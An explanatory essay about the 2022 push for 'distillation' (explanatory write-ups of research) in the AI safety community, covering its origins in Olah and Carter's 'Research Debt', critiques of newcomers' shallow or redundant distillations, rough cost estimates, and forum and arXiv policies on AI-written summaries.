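# Criticism of distillation in AI safety: quality, oversupply and value

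## Why did AI safety researchers ask for more distillation?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. In this field, "distillation" means explaining or summarising existing research to make it easier to understand. (Model distillation is unrelated. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, describes it as training one AI model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.) A distiller is someone who distils research regularly and has become skilled at it. A distillation's source is the paper, post or research programme it explains.

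In May 2021, for example, the researcher Scott Garrabrant posted "Finite Factored Sets", which sets out a new mathematical way to represent cause and effect. About a year and a half later, Magdalena Wache (2022) explained the theory with drawings and short exercises in *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*. A LessWrong moderator wrote that the drawings had prompted a new way to think of a factored set, as a box. A set of six outcomes, say, becomes a grid two cells wide and three long, and each outcome has its own position in the grid. On LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page, the distillation has 189 points, a total of readers' votes, and the original has 157. The distillation takes about half as long to read.

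Most of the work discussed here, and nearly all of the debate about it, appeared on three websites. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning that grew into a main public venue for discussing AI risk. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, more technical site about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI safety among its main causes. None of these sites requires peer review, so anyone who writes an explanation can share it with the field the same day.

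### Research debt

The case for distillation predates its popularity on these forums. It comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah wrote and Shan Carter illustrated for Distill, the online journal Olah founded. *Research Debt* compares learning a field to climbing a mountain on which every generation piles more stones. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is avoidable, though researchers tend to treat it as a rite of passage. The essay calls the avoidable part a debt, by analogy with the technical debt programmers take on when they write hurried code that is harder to maintain later.

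"Research Debt" (Olah and Carter, 2017) describes four forms of research debt. The first is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and each reader has to struggle with it alone. The second is undigested ideas, which are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies and language for them. The third is bad abstractions and notation, which survive because a field gets stuck with the first formalism it tried. For example, an object with extra electrons counts as negative. The fourth is noise, where there are more papers than anyone can filter.

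Noise is the part of research debt most relevant to the later criticism of distillation. Olah and Carter think it is the main way that experts experience research debt, and they trace it partly to bad explanation. Readers often want a single sentence saying what a paper shows, and struggle to find it. Authors also broadcast their work to everyone to reach the few people who are interested, and institutions reward researchers for being prolific. A good distillation reduces noise by supplying the missing sentence, but a distillation that nobody needed adds to it.

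The mechanism underneath is what they call interpretive labour, the work needed to get an idea from one mind to another. The explainer can do most of it, or can do the minimum and leave the rest to the reader. When one person explains to many, the two options stop being equivalent, because the explainer pays once and every reader pays separately. Olah and Carter write the cost as *a + bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining, *b* is the effort each reader needs to understand, and *N* is the number of people. Suppose a researcher can dash off an explanation in 10 hours that takes each reader 5 hours to understand, or spend 40 hours on one that takes each reader 2. The total cost in hours, counting writer and readers together, is then:

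| Readers | Quick explanation | Careful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 44 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 510 | 240 |

After ten readers, the time saved equals the extra 30 hours of writing, and each further reader adds to the net saving. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers each, so saving every reader one second saves about 30 hours per post.

The essay derives the expression for a slightly different case, in which a group of researchers are all trying to understand each other. Each member writes one explanation and reads everyone else's, so the time each person spends also grows with the size of the group. With the same numbers, if each researcher has 100 hours for communication, a group of quick explainers can grow to 19 people before its members can no longer keep up with one another, while a group of careful explainers can grow to 31. Beyond that size, people specialise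 and the field fragments, so Olah and Carter hold that the quality of explanation limits how large a field can usefully become.

The expression assumes that the explanation lowers *b* and that *N* counts only people who read it. In the example above, a careful explanation with six readers takes more time than it saves. The expression also leaves out what the writer learns by writing, which was a large part of why newcomers wrote distillations.

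Olah and Carter argued that good explanation often transforms an idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. One person writing a textbook cannot do this for a whole field, because the effort is spread too thin. They also wrote that "We can't outsource distillation to less skilled non-experts", a sentence that critics of the 2022 wave later returned to. In the essay, it supports a complaint about careers. They thought plenty of people wanted to do this work but had no career path, few places to learn and few role models, because other researchers did not regard distillation as a real contribution.

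Distill was meant to help by giving such work a journal to appear in. When its editors announced a hiatus in July 2021, they explained that they now saw the main obstacle as the effort and unusual combination of scientific and design expertise each article required, rather than the lack of a venue (Distill, 2021). Some early articles had each taken more than 50 hours of the volunteer editors' help, and several editors burned out. Distill published original research as well as explanations, so its experience is only partly evidence about distillation. Hamidah Oderinwale's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) argues that explanations are still falling behind the volume of new research.

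### The call for distillers

The vocabulary became prominent on the EA Forum in March 2022, when Lizka (2022), in *Distillation and research debt*, posted excerpts from the essay and urged more people to read it. About three weeks later, *Call For Distillers*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), set off the wave of interest in distillation. It began with the problem that many technical alignment researchers write up their ideas badly, and those who write well spend a lot of time on it. Wentworth used himself as an example. He had published a result about abstraction roughly two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it took that long, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

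Wentworth proposed a division of labour, with two kinds of distilling job. An independent distiller works alone on published research, explaining what the work is for, inventing new examples, and reducing an argument to the intuitive story behind it. Wentworth's model was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, though Wentworth had a more technical audience in mind. An adjunct distiller joins one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. That saves the researchers time, and it can speed up the research itself, since a good example sometimes helps researchers understand their own theory. Wentworth's example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

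The skills he listed are demanding. A distiller has to write, draw, generate intuitive examples while reading or discussing a mathematical argument, and extract the core story from it. The distiller also has to do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to spend much effort on it. Olah and Carter call this work interpretive labour. An adjunct needs to write decent pieces quickly and without perfectionism, while an independent distiller needs to work without much help from the researcher.

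Wentworth's advice on getting started was far more relaxed. He suggested that aspiring independent distillers pick some research, distill it, and show the results in a grant application, though he warned that they might need practice before their distillations became very good. He also thought Xu's route, distilling for a while on the way to doing research, was a good strategy that many would follow, although he expected long-term specialists to become better at distillation. So Wentworth asked for specialists but also gave beginners a reason to write one or two pieces and move on.

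Jonas Hallgren, who began planning a distillation course around the time of the call, later argued that distillation also helps researchers solve problems. A researcher who gets stuck looks for a similar problem that another research programme has already worked on and tries to apply the same method. In Hallgren's invented example, a researcher in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complex for it to model exactly, borrows from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. That work offers seven perspectives, one of which helps. The researcher can try more perspectives if each one takes less time to understand.

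In Hallgren's account, distillation helps by reducing background reading and clarifying what each approach is good for. Hallgren also proposed a more ambitious kind, in which the distiller re-examines one research programme using the methods of another and identifies open questions. The mechanism is plausible, and it gives distillation a value to experts apart from helping newcomers. But Hallgren gave no example of a distillation that had transferred a method between programmes, and had little confidence in the estimate of how much research would speed up. The work is also demanding, because the distiller must know two programmes well enough to notice that they share a problem.

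### What followed in 2022

One training programme was using distillation before Wentworth's post appeared. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had set up SERI MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars) to pair aspiring researchers with mentors. At the end of its first trial, in December 2021, every participant wrote a distillation and expansion of earlier research chosen from a list by Hubinger. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021) announced that 10 to 15 of these posts were expected within about ten days. Hubinger would use them to decide which participants went on to novel research.

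Others soon repeated the call. On 23 April 2022 an effective altruism group at UC Berkeley announced a distillation contest for students, citing the need for more distillers. *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) listed recruiting computer science students who had never heard of alignment as the contest's first aim, and "potentially" producing useful distillations as its last. In August, Julian Hazell's *Another call for EA distillers* (2022) extended Wentworth's idea to effective altruism as a whole and proposed that one person or a small team summarise its important ideas as a dedicated job.

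SERI MATS ran its first full-scale round that summer, with 31 scholars and 7 mentors, according to MATS's profile of alumnus Johannes Treutlein. The schedule in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* had four weeks of reading and discussion, then a two-week research sprint to test whether scholar and mentor suited each other. Three days after the sprint was due to end, a scholar posted a distillation of Hubinger's work on how to judge whether a training plan would produce safe AI.

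Wentworth, a mentor that summer, took a different approach. In *MATS Models* (2022) he describes teams made up of a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who draws out the theorist's half-formed ideas in conversation and writes up the team's work. That role is close to the adjunct role in his call. He also had participants practice the skills directly. In one exercise, a participant reads an unfamiliar paper's abstract and stops after each sentence to invent a concrete example, while a partner complains that the example is too vague.

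The most deliberate attempt to train distillers was the six-week course that Hallgren led with Callum McDougall. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) said participants would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation helpful, one learning how to understand difficult material, two writing, and one reviewing the result and considering how to distill for a living. The organisers wanted people who had finished an introductory AI safety course or had equivalent knowledge. They admitted that they were not sure what makes a distillation great, and thanked Wentworth for telling them to rebuild the practicum from scratch. They planned three to five groups of three or four, or at most 20 people, while the Berkeley contest drew 48 entries.

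Those two numbers partly explain why a request for specialists produced so many single pieces by beginners. Training a distiller takes months of practice and feedback, which somebody has to fund, while one distillation takes a few weeks and produces something a judge can score. The contest needed entries. SERI MATS regarded mentor time as its scarcest resource and wanted strong filters for applicants, and a written explanation of somebody's work is a convenient filter. Neither needed the same person to keep writing distillations.

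Distillation also appealed to beginners. A chemistry student fairly new to technical AI commented on the EA Forum copy of *Call For Distillers* that distilling looked like a way to learn faster "while being impactful", and asked where to find research worth distilling. The LessWrong moderator who promoted the original post had similarly recommended distillation as a way for people joining the field to start contributing. Wentworth later conceded that his post had missed the main bottleneck. A commenter looking back on the wave of distillation wrote that contests and training exercises had mostly produced distillations rather than the distillers the title had asked for.

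## Are newcomers' distillations shallow or wrong?

The fullest criticism of the call for distillers is Issa Rice's *How to get people to produce more great exposition?*, posted on LessWrong on 25 May 2022, seven weeks after the call. Rice tried to work out why Wentworth's post and the Berkeley contest had been so irritating to read. Rice uses "exposition" to mean explanatory writing, including distillations. Rice also wanted more great exposition, but objected to how the field was trying to get it.

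Rice compared four strategies, each of which makes sense as the main one only under certain assumptions. Encouragement, including posts like Wentworth's, works best if plenty of people can already explain research well and just need to hear that others want explanations. Money, such as prizes and grants, makes sense if those people exist but have little reason to spend time explaining. Rice noted that money can also work if few people explain well, as long as funders can identify them. Mentorship depends on some people having the skill and being able to teach it in person. Treating exposition as a science makes sense if nobody has yet worked out what makes an explanation good.

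Rice thought the last of these assumptions was closest to the truth. On this view, explaining depends heavily on taste and is hard to learn alone. Almost nobody does it well, and even those who sometimes succeed can't do so reliably or without great effort. If so, encouraging and paying more people to write will mostly produce "a bunch of mediocre explanations". Rice contrasted the skill with writing mathematical proofs. Bright high school students are terrible at both, but they can reliably get better at proofs by taking a course or working through some textbooks, while no such course exists for explanations.

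Mentorship is at least a serious response to the difficulty, and Rice supported it as a secondary strategy. But a mentor can teach only a few people, and what the mentor knows about good explanation tends not to spread beyond them.

A reply under the post explains why teaching experience may not be enough. A tutor can see when a student is confused, answer questions and change course, but a writer has to predict what will confuse readers.

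### Wentworth's reply

In a comment on this post, Wentworth broadly agreed with it and conceded that his call had missed the main bottleneck. He still thought the call had been worth writing, because it took him little effort. He also shared Rice's impression that no one really knows how to produce great explanations.

He disagreed about how hard it is to find people who can. Explainers publish their work, and readers need less expertise to judge an explanation than to judge most other kinds of work. The main trap he saw was the illusion of transparency, where an explanation makes readers feel they understand something they don't. Readers can mostly avoid it by putting their new understanding to use.

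If Wentworth is right, funders could find the few people who explain well and pay them to keep going. That is a good reason to fund distillers, but not to ask beginners to write distillations. His test is also easier to apply to an explanation of a theorem, where readers can try an exercise, than to one of a broad strategy for making AI safe, where there may be no exercise to try.

Wentworth expected progress in explaining to be unusually easy, because few people have studied how to do it and writers can quickly find out whether an explanation worked.

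### Exposition as a science

Rice described what that progress might look like in *Exposition as science* (2022), posted six weeks later. One suggestion is to pick a genre of explanation and try to write the best example of it. Rice had tried this in 2020 with a blog of solutions to the exercises in Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, and finished about a third of them. The blog gave several proofs where an exercise allowed them, explained how to think of a solution, and let readers ask questions under each exercise. Rice also paid for an independent review so that readers could judge the quality. These ideas weren't hard to come up with, so Rice concluded that people hadn't been trying very hard to write good solutions manuals.

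Another suggestion is to improve one component of explanations at a time. Rice sorted mathematical examples into four kinds: obvious examples, surprising examples, obvious non-examples and surprising non-examples. For prime numbers, 7 is an obvious example and 2 is a surprising one, because it is even. An obvious non-example is 10, and a surprising one is 91, which looks prime but equals 7 times 13. Rice thought most textbooks stick to the obvious examples and occasionally add a surprising non-example. *Explanation science*, a short note on Rice's wiki, uses this list as its main illustration of the approach, since a writer can use it to check that nothing is missing.

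A newcomer could use that checklist immediately. But Rice thought the most important part of explaining a subject is finding a better way to look at it, and that a writer can get all the small techniques right and still miss this. One of Rice's examples is Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which puts off determinants as long as possible. Axler had to rework the proofs of many results to do that, which is far beyond someone with a few weeks' experience of the subject. Rice wasn't sure whether such work belongs to explainers or to researchers in the field.

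*Exposition as science* is a list of ideas, which Rice called disorganised, and it doesn't measure whether readers learn more from explanations written this way. A commenter on Wentworth's call had suggested a simple test: sit next to someone from the intended audience while they read a draft, ask them to think aloud, and watch where they get stuck. A newcomer could do this as easily as an expert.

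### Useful mainly to the writer

The harshest judgement came from a commenter on Rice's first post, who thought distillation was "just plain hard". They wrote that most of the distillations they had seen on LessWrong, including a fair number of their own, had been "useful as a learning exercise but completely useless for most other people".

The commenter was apparently the alignment researcher Adam Shimi. Rice shared a draft of the sequel with the commenter, and the sequel thanks Shimi for comments on a draft. Shimi was an experienced distiller by then. LessWrong's tag page *Distillation & Pedagogy* lists Shimi's long explanations of two technical research programmes, from 2020 and 2021, and a November 2020 question asking for examples of great distillers. So the criticism came from someone who had distilled research before the wave and was willing to call some of this work a failure. It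 is still one person's impression, given without a list of the distillations it was based on.

Readers' votes are a rough check on quality. Eight posts from 2022 on the same tag page have titles that call them distillations of AI safety work. Seven have between 7 and 42 points. The eighth, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses: a Distillation and Critical Appraisal*, has 150 and, judging by its title, appraises the theory as well as explaining it. This fits the view that most distillations gave readers little, but votes also depend on how well known the author is and how many people care about the topic. Some of the eight authors may not have been newcomers.

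### What a summary leaves out

Shimi apparently gave a reason for the shallowness in a separate discussion about how alignment researchers present their ideas. Another researcher had complained that posts often fail to state their key insight or how confident the author is. The researcher gave the example of Evan Hubinger's posts on myopia, the idea of building AI systems that care only about the near term. The researcher had taken ages to work out a response to these posts, but would have known at once why they disagreed if the posts had made clear which insight the approach depended on.

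Shimi agreed, and gave this as one reason to doubt that newcomers should be distillers. Picking out the assumptions and the new parts of a piece of research takes a deep understanding of the problem, the ideas behind it and the rest of the field. Without that, Shimi wrote, a distiller can at best produce a decent summary, "and we need more".

A summary can easily leave out how confident the original writer was. The researcher who complained about the myopia posts had once published a series on shaping the goals of AI systems, with a disclaimer that every technique in it was speculative brainstorming. Someone summarizing all the techniques in a page might well drop the disclaimer, since it is short and doesn't describe any of them. The summary would then look like a list of recommendations.

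Distillations lose assumptions in a similar way. Suppose a paper finds that a training method made a small AI model answer honestly on questions where the researchers could check every answer. A summary might say that the method makes models honest. This is shorter and easier to remember, but it omits the condition safety researchers would most want to know about, because they worry most about questions where nobody can check the answer. An expert would see the problem immediately, but a newcomer might think the condition was a routine detail of the experiment.

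Source texts often don't explain their motivation. A commenter on Wentworth's call complained that mathematical writers tend to explain what problem they are solving only at the start, if at all, and leave readers to guess why a theorem matters. A distiller can't recover this motivation by shortening the text, and has to know it already, work it out from other research, or ask the author.

This also explains why a newcomer's short summary of a paper may be worth little, even if it is decent. Many sources already have an abstract by someone who understands the work better. When a LessWrong reader asked for somebody to distill a long post, another user asked whether the abstract would do. The reader conceded that it might, but said a distillation should also clarify the assumptions and give examples that convey the thinking that produced the post as well as its content.

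### A distillation that took three days

Understanding the material may not always be the hard part of distillation. In May 2022, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa distilled one of Wentworth's mathematical results. The post took about three days to write, but Kwa needed only two or three hours of that to understand the mathematics. Wentworth probably spent about two hours reading several drafts and discussing them with Kwa.

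Kwa was still dissatisfied. The point of the original now seemed fairly obvious to Kwa, who thought the distillation had used far too many words to explain it. Kwa wrote that perhaps Wentworth saw the interpretation of the mathematics as deep and Kwa didn't.

The idea may have been simple, in which case Kwa understood it and had picked a source that didn't need much explaining. Or Kwa may have followed every step but missed why the result mattered, which is the kind of understanding Shimi had in mind. The two cases feel the same to the person writing the distillation, and a newcomer is even less likely to tell them apart.

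Kwa concluded that distillers could add more by explaining the work of people other than Wentworth, who already writes clearly by the standards of the field. Kwa suggested Paul Christiano's blog posts, which are famously hard to follow and which people had distilled successfully before. Kwa also thought many of the most valuable distillations would involve asking researchers for ideas they were too busy to write down. A beginner can do this if they know enough to ask good questions.

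### Should a distillation be shorter than its source?

Wentworth was still unhappy with many distillations a year later. Sharat Jacob Jacob, a newcomer who had attended workshops in Wentworth's part of SERI MATS, asked him about them and reported his answer in *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?* (Jacob, 2023). Wentworth still believed in distillation, but said that a growing number of pieces just repeated the source or cut it down to the main insights. He thought a distillation should often be longer than its source.

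If the aim is to save the reader effort, it makes sense for a distillation to be longer than its source. Cutting words doesn't by itself make the material easier to understand. A dense page of mathematics can take an afternoon to understand, while five pages with pictures and examples might take half an hour.

Several people blamed the word "distillation". One commenter on Wentworth's call pointed out that distillation in chemistry removes the excess and leaves something concentrated, which is more like a proof with almost no English than a good explanation of that proof. The commenter preferred "pedagogy". Another, who was looking to pay distillers, wanted "dilution & blending". This person could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but most readers couldn't follow the jumps from one sentence to the next. Others defended the term, arguing that a distiller removes the jargon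 and leaves the main ideas.

Confusion about the word "distillation" may have affected what people wrote. A commenter in a later discussion had taken the word, as Wentworth and the Berkeley contest used it, to mean presenting existing work in a way that is "more understandable or more concise". Being concise is much easier than being understandable, so a beginner with that definition might reasonably think a summary was enough.

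Jacob proposed splitting distillations into "expansive" ones, which expand on the source until each paragraph is easy to follow, and "contractive" ones, which summarise its key points. Contractive distillations would help readers cover many papers and notice which are confusing enough to need a longer explanation. Jacob also separated pieces that explain the source in its own terms from those that offer new intuitions through stories and analogies, and suspected that a contractive piece in the source's own terms, which is roughly the kind Wentworth was complaining about, might be useless.

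However, length is a poor guide to quality. Kwa considered their own distillation too long, while Wache's account of finite factored sets is shorter than the original but adds something new.

What counts as a distillation also depends on the reader. Jacob distilled the opening post of *Risks From Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, which is about AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. A commenter replied that *Risks From Learned Optimization* was itself one of the field's most valuable distillations, because it set out ideas that many alignment researchers were already using. Jacob, a newcomer, had found every sentence dense. Both can be right, and a simpler version could help beginners without telling researchers anything new.

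### Are they wrong as well?

Inaccuracy is a more serious charge than shallowness because an inaccurate distillation leaves readers with false beliefs instead of just wasting their time. A commenter under Rice's first post argued that good exposition needs a deep understanding of the subject, knowledge of how to teach, and general writing skill. Someone who lacks only the understanding, according to the commenter, will produce explanations that are "very popular but misleading", which would make newcomers who write well the main concern.

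There is little evidence that newcomers' distillations often misled readers, and documented cases are scarce compared with complaints about shallowness. Rice, Shimi and Wentworth complained about mediocre, useless or repetitive distillations, but in those complaints they cited none that got its source wrong.

One reason may be that distillations tend not to be both shallow and wrong. Someone who lightly rewords a paper has few chances to introduce a mistake, apart from leaving out a caveat. New examples, analogies and intuitive stories make a distillation useful, but each can be wrong. If newcomers had followed Wentworth's advice to expand on their sources, they would probably have written more useful distillations and made more errors.

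Errors may also have gone unnoticed. Of the seven lower-scoring distillations from 2022, two have no comments and two have only one comment each. Correcting a distillation requires knowing the source well, and people who do have the least reason to read a beginner's explanation of it. So the lack of public corrections is only weak evidence that the distillations were accurate.

The source's author would catch many of these mistakes by checking a draft, as Wentworth did for Kwa. But that check wouldn't settle whether the distillation is useful. Wentworth once declined to offer prizes for distillations of his own work, partly because their audience is "everyone except me".

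AI systems can now write summaries too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the scientific texts they summarised, looking for conclusions broader than the original supported. For example, a finding about the patients in one trial might become a claim about patients in general. Most of the models overgeneralised in this way even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by people.

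Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in that study, so its figures don't show how accurate AI summaries are today. It also didn't test beginners or AI safety research. But it measured the same error as in the honesty example above, where a summary drops a condition and makes a narrow result sound general. Anyone with the source could check newcomers' distillations for this error in the same way, claim by claim.

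## Are there too many distillations, and what do they cost?

Inaccurate distillations harm their readers, and mediocre ones can make good distillations harder for everyone to find. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, made the second complaint in a comment under *Call For Distillers*, apparently in December 2023 or January 2024, when LessWrong users were reviewing the posts of 2022.

Raemon thought some distillations from the wave had been great, but many had felt "kinda meh", and the word "distillation" in a title now made Raemon flinch a little. People naturally write a distillation while trying to understand something, and Raemon had sometimes encouraged them to. Each writer was doing something reasonable, but most weren't skilled yet, so together they lowered the average quality.

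Raemon didn't hold any of this against the original post, because Wentworth had listed the skills a distiller needs and recommended investing in them. Raemon also wasn't sure the post had caused the wave, since the field seemed ready for one anyway.

The average quality of distillations can fall even as the number of good ones rises. Suppose skilled distillers write 10 pieces in a year, of which 8 are worth reading, and beginners then add 40, of which 8 are worth reading. The number of good distillations has doubled, but the share worth reading has dropped from 80% to 32%. This helps readers who can spot the good ones from the title and author, but other readers may stop opening any distillations, including those by skilled distillers.

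Raemon's flinch suggests that some of this had happened. But it is one person's reaction, and Raemon, as a moderator, sees far more posts than most readers.

### How many distillations were there?

"Too many distillations" could mean that there are too many in total, that too many explain the same sources, or that too few are good. The total is the easiest to check. LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page lists 169 posts, including these:

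| Year | Posts under the tag | Titles containing "distil" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 1 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1 |
| 2022 | 44 | 15 |
| 2023 | 42 | 11 |
| 2024 | 24 | 2 |
| 2025 | 11 | 0 |

The number of tagged posts quadrupled in 2022 and was back to its old level by 2025. Even at the peak, only about one appeared every eight days. LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives a total of 5,330 posts for 2022, so the tag covers less than 1% of them.

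The tag is a rough measure because it includes posts about teaching in general and misses many distillations. The Berkeley contest alone received 48 entries, more than the number of tagged posts from all of 2022. Entries that never appeared on LessWrong took up the time of students and judges, but not of LessWrong readers.

Many of the posts with the word in their titles aren't distillations. Only eight of the fifteen from 2022 are distillations of AI safety research, and most of the others are calls, contests and announcements. Of the eleven from 2023, one is a distillation of a particular researcher's ideas. Four are round-ups of new answers on AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, and the rest mostly advertise fellowships and events or discuss distillation itself. So Raemon may have been tired of the campaign for distillation as well as the distillations themselves.

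Since 2024 the word "distillation" has almost disappeared from titles, although some people still write distillations under other names. One of the more popular later posts, from December 2024, is called *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*.

So distillations never crowded out other posts on LessWrong, though there could still have been too few good ones. An EA Forum commenter, grant, suggested a reason: a good distiller needs much the same skills as a good researcher, and most people with those skills choose research for its status and impact. If so, asking for more distillations does little to increase the number of good ones, because the people best able to write them are doing research instead.

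grant still thought a newcomer could write a distillation that was good without being great, if a senior researcher checked it for errors. Checking takes the researcher much less time than writing the piece would.

### What one distillation costs

*Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions*, Kwa's distillation of a post by Wentworth, took about three days plus two hours of Wentworth's time, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. It came out in May 2022, apparently in response to a request for a distillation that Wentworth had published ten days earlier. LessWrong estimates that Wentworth's post takes two minutes to read and Kwa's takes six, but reading time is a poor measure of the effort needed to understand either.

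The post took 26 hours, assuming that Kwa worked eight-hour days. If Wentworth's time is worth the same as anyone else's and the post saves each person it helps one hour, it has to help 26 people to be worth writing. The one-hour saving is a guess, but a plausible one for a result that took Kwa two or three hours to understand.

Some people will also open the post, skim it and learn nothing. If 200 people do this for six minutes each, together they lose 20 hours. An hour of an experienced researcher's time may be worth more to the field than an hour of a newcomer's. If each of Wentworth's hours counts as ten, the total rises by another 18 hours.

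| Costs included | People who must each save an hour |
|---|---|
| Kwa's 24 hours and Wentworth's 2 | 26 |
| The same, plus 20 hours of fruitless skimming | 46 |
| The same, with each of Wentworth's hours counted as ten | 64 |

In this example, the skimming takes almost as much time as the writing. Skimming time also grows with the audience, so a disappointing distillation wastes more time if a moderator promotes it than if nobody notices it. Most of the 2022 distillations got few votes and few comments. If they also had few readers, most of the time they wasted was spent writing them.

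If each of the 48 contest entries had taken as long as Kwa's post, the students would have spent 1,152 hours on them, or about 29 working weeks. They probably spent less, and this estimate leaves out anything they gained by writing.

Giving more weight to experts' time can also make a distillation look better. If each expert reader saves an hour and that hour counts as ten, seven experts are enough to cover the highest figure in the table. An explanation that a few busy researchers use may therefore be worth more than one that many beginners enjoy. Kwa's post has 24 points and one comment, which don't show whether it helped seven experts or 64 beginners, or whether it helped anyone.

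### Several explanations of the same source

A new distillation saves readers less time if somebody has already explained the source well. Suppose Wentworth's result takes two and a half hours to understand from the original and an hour and a half from Kwa's post. Another writer then spends 26 hours on a version that takes an hour and a quarter. The new version saves each reader an hour and a quarter compared with the original, but most of its readers could have used Kwa's post, so it saves them only 15 minutes. At that rate, it needs 104 readers to break even, instead of about 21.

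If the new version is no better than Kwa's, its benefit to those readers never makes up for the effort of writing it. It can still be worth writing for people who couldn't follow Kwa's version or never came across it.

Overlaps like this did happen. *Distillation & Pedagogy* lists four posts introducing infra-Bayesianism and three explaining work on eliciting latent knowledge, the two research programmes in Hallgren's example, though one of those three covers a single researcher's thoughts and proposal.

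The infra-Bayesianism posts suggest that explaining the same theory more than once can be useful. Adam Shimi published a long written explanation in January 2021, which has 61 points. In March 2022 the theory's developers were still advertising for someone to help communicate it. A video series for beginners followed that September and has 140 points, the most of the four. A written introduction from 2023 has 16. The videos were at least the third attempt, and readers seem to have valued them because they offered something the earlier attempts didn't.

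Two explanations of the same paper can also serve different purposes. In December 2024, a user called Dalcy published the illustrated summary mentioned above and, eight days later, a separate explanation of the paper's proof. A reader who only wants to know what the paper shows can skip the second post.

Choosing the source well matters more than avoiding every overlap. Kwa suggested distilling highly relevant academic papers as well as Christiano's blog posts. The same three days of work could save each reader much more time if the paper is opaque. When a researcher has never written their ideas down, readers have no original to consult.

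In August 2023, brook used similar criteria when asking EA Forum readers *What AI Posts Do You Want Distilled?* A source should be important for more people to understand, hard to read and less well known than it deserves. But brook didn't ask whether anyone had already explained the source. The next day, brook published an introduction to AI systems that develop their own goals. *Risks From Learned Optimization*, which Jacob also distilled, covers the same subject.

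The replies to brook show how people might have avoided duplication. A volunteer at AISafety.info pointed to the site's prioritised list of topics it hadn't yet covered, and another person working on a distillation project offered to coordinate. Under Wentworth's call, a commenter had suggested that researchers say how much each proposed distillation would be worth to them, and that a funder match the amount. Writers would then at least have known what researchers wanted before spending three days on a distillation.

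### Does a distillation take attention from its source?

A distillation might also reduce the recognition the source's author gets, if people read and cite the explanation instead. The best evidence comes from academic review articles, which summarise many papers. In *Creative Destruction* (2021), Peter McMahan and Daniel McFarland examined millions of journal articles and found that papers cited by a formal review generally lost a large share of their future citations, with later authors typically citing the review instead.

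Reviews usually sort a topic into clusters and point out a few papers that connect them. Those papers, however, received more attention afterwards. A review therefore makes a crowded literature easier to understand partly by directing readers away from most of it.

This applies only loosely to distillations on LessWrong. A typical distillation explains one source and links to it, so it doesn't single out a few papers from a hundred. Its author is also usually less prominent than the source's, while formal reviews tend to carry authority. And a source that loses a citation to a distillation doesn't necessarily lose a reader, since some people who read Wache's pictures of finite factored sets would never have finished Garrabrant's original.

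The comparison works better for newsletters and reading lists that summarise many posts. Whoever compiles them decides what busy people see, so researchers whose posts are left out could lose readers even if the posts are good.

### When anyone can ask for a summary

AI systems can now produce a summary in seconds, which removes most of the writing time in Kwa's example. If somebody spends an hour generating and checking a summary before posting it, one reader who saves an hour is enough to make up for that time. But the 200 people who skim it and gain nothing still lose 20 hours. Readers, and the moderators who have to decide what readers see, now bear almost all of the burden that used to fall on the writer.

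The forums now have rules to limit this. The EA Forum's moderators describe posts that look worth reading but contain no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by repetition. They make low-quality AI-written posts less visible and require disclosure of AI use, but let readers decide whether to read them. They also move AI-written posts off the front page more often than other posts because they find them worse on average.

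Disclosure of AI use didn't work well. Some authors declared AI use that didn't matter, while others posted barely edited AI text and claimed to have revised it substantially. Since July 2026, the EA Forum has been testing automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, an AI-writing detector that moderators had found remarkably accurate.

LessWrong is stricter about the text itself. In its earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, it told people not to submit unedited or lightly edited AI output, and barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Its updated 2026 policy requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections. One commenter objected that this treats very different amounts of human work alike. They often dictate a full draft, have an AI system tidy it up, and then edit the result. They worried that readers would take the label as a sign to ignore the post.

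Raemon favored strictness about AI text partly because posts have to be reliably true and moderators have to be able to confirm that with little effort. Raemon thought LessWrong would benefit from AI text only if it was at least as good as the work of the top half of the site's users, and perhaps the top quarter. At the time, some of it was about as good as the bottom quarter of the site's content. Models have improved greatly since that comment, but moderators still need time to check what people submit.

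arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers share papers before publication, has the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review. AI had made reviews quick to write, and arXiv complained that most of those it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule is a close parallel to the criticism of distillation, because it singles out work that summarises other work.

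Under any of these rules, people can still ask an AI system for a private summary, which raises the standard for published distillations. Like a second distillation of Wentworth's result, a new one is worth only as much as it improves on what readers could get anyway. A short summary of a clear paper may add almost nothing, but a distillation based on conversations with the researcher can still add a lot, since an AI system that has only the paper doesn't have what the researcher left out.

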